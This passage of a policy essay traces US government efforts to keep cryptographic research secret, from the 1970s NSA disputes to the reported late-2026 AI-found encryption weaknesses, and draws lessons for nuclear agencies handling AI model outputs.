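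The government could also use patent law to keep inventions secret. In 1978 it ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret after he applied for a patent on it. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. In May of that year, Justice Department lawyers advised that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional.

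Because its legal position was so weak, the agency tried persuasion. Its director, Bobby Inman, asked for talks with universities, and the American Council on Education brought together a group of academics and agency representatives. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send papers to the agency before publication but could refuse any changes it asked for. A committee could advise on disputes. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even a voluntary system would hold back research.

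Many cryptography researchers voluntarily submitted papers to the US National Security Agency for review before publication, and the agency asked for relatively few changes. The system worked only if everyone who had a copy of a paper cooperated. In 1989 the agency persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, but a reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

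IBM kept a secret for much longer. While designing an encryption standard in the 1970s, its researchers found a powerful way to attack codes. They built the standard to resist it and, after discussions with the NSA, didn't publish the method. Academics published it independently around 1990. Because IBM had already protected the standard, its silence did little harm to users and was easier to justify.

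### The discoveries of late 2026

RSA would fail against a large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers. Nobody has built one that large. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first "post-quantum" standards, encryption methods that should resist attacks by quantum computers. Two of them rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

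On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published research in which unreleased Claude models found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind those two standards. It had first shared the results with the government and outside cryptographers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The cryptographers concluded that the attack would need more computation than known attacks (Knodel, 2026, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*), so the standards were as safe in practice as before.

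Some details of the private review became public. According to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson said he had been briefed, and he posted a scrambled version of the paper's title. Someone unscrambled it the next morning. Rumours about broken encryption were already spreading, and the people who could have corrected them had agreed to wait.

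On 2 December the National Security Agency issued a more serious warning. It said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. In a separate notice with two other government offices, it said the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat". The agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

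A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's lattice papers, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times carried as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Many readers had connected the warning with those papers. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, as quoted in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

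On 5 December, a joint statement by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI settled the question of who had made the discovery. The companies said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses didn't affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

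### Why a distant threat is urgent

A spy can record an encrypted message today and read it when the code becomes breakable. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the number of years an organisation needs to change its encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old method. The organisation is in trouble if

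*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years and the hospital needs five years to switch encryption methods. It will still be sending records with the old method at the end of the fifth year, so that method has to stay secure for 25 years. If the hospital switches in one year, the old method has to stay secure for 21.

An AI discovery that makes *z* smaller can therefore cause a problem long before anyone breaks a code. The government can't easily change *x* or *z*, so it is pressing organisations to reduce *y*. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gave agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own changes in the first half of 2027.

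### Restrictions on AI research into codes

Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed that they limited access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The National Security Agency may also have asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the agency had made this request some weeks earlier. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) described the report as an unconfirmed account from unnamed sources in one outlet, although *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (KIberblick,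 2026) credited the Financial Times with the same report. As of 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it.

OpenAI may have acted before the public warning. Faisal also relays a report in The Information that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions could break cryptography. Even if both reports are accurate, it's unclear whether Chen was responding to the agency or to his own researchers' findings.

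In their joint statement, the companies didn't mention a request to pause, but they defended their testing because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that trying to break cryptography strengthens it. The companies probably cited her to signal politely that they didn't want a long or complete pause.

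Her argument is strong for systems that people can replace. It is weaker for equipment that nobody can update, since the owners can do little about an early discovery except buy something new. The National Security Agency asked operators to plan for replacing such equipment, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. A small team working under tight security may be a reasonable compromise, because it keeps looking for weaknesses while fewer people can leak them. But if the agency controlled the team, it would also have an interest in keeping useful weaknesses for its own spying, a conflict that dates back to its dispute with Hellman.

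Secrecy also caused problems that week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that conflicting warnings had unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements. The companies could have named themselves on 2 December without revealing any mathematics, which would have removed at least one subject of speculation.

### Which conditions hold for nuclear agencies

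The researchers in these cases cooperated partly because others had power over them. The NIH funded the flu researchers, who also needed journals to publish their work. The National Security Agency had much less power over academics, so it had to accept a voluntary system. The NNSA can't use grants to influence AI developers, but the law gives it a stronger position on nuclear secrets than officials had in biology or cryptography.

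A shared interest in fixing the flaw mattered at least as much. DNA suppliers wanted better screening programs, and AI companies use the same encryption as everyone else. An AI developer doesn't depend as directly on nuclear secrecy, though it has strong reasons to avoid a scandal or a prosecution. It can also do less to fix the problem, because weak encryption can be replaced but nobody can change how a nuclear weapon works. Once a model's explanation has spread, the developer can only stop the model from repeating it.

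Researchers also found it easier to stop if they knew when they could resume. The pause before Asilomar ended with a conference, and Microsoft's team could publish once suppliers had made their repairs. Nuclear information may stay secret indefinitely, but the NNSA and a developer could still set time limits on particular steps without revealing the secret answers. For example, they could agree on a 30-day wait for a model's second test.

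Outside experts helped people trust the results. Independent cryptographers checked Anthropic's lattice papers before publication, and qualified biologists can apply for Microsoft's data. The nuclear power industry's own inspections also relied on engineers from other companies. Very few people outside the NNSA and its laboratories could review a test of an AI model's nuclear risks, though retired weapons designers who still have clearances might be able to serve on a small review panel.

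The number of people involved may matter most over time. In 1974 a letter could reach nearly everyone able to do the experiments. Only a few companies now train frontier models, so a nuclear agency can still speak to most of them. But Anthropic and OpenAI warned that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research, and an agreement between the NNSA and two American companies wouldn't bind other laboratories.

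In the cryptography case, the AI companies found the weaknesses before the government announced them and knew how serious they were. But if an unreleased model produced a new idea about weapon design, the company's staff might not recognise it, and if they did, they might already be holding Restricted Data on an ordinary computer. The NNSA and the developers should agree beforehand whom staff would call, who may look at the model's answer, and what happens to copies of it.
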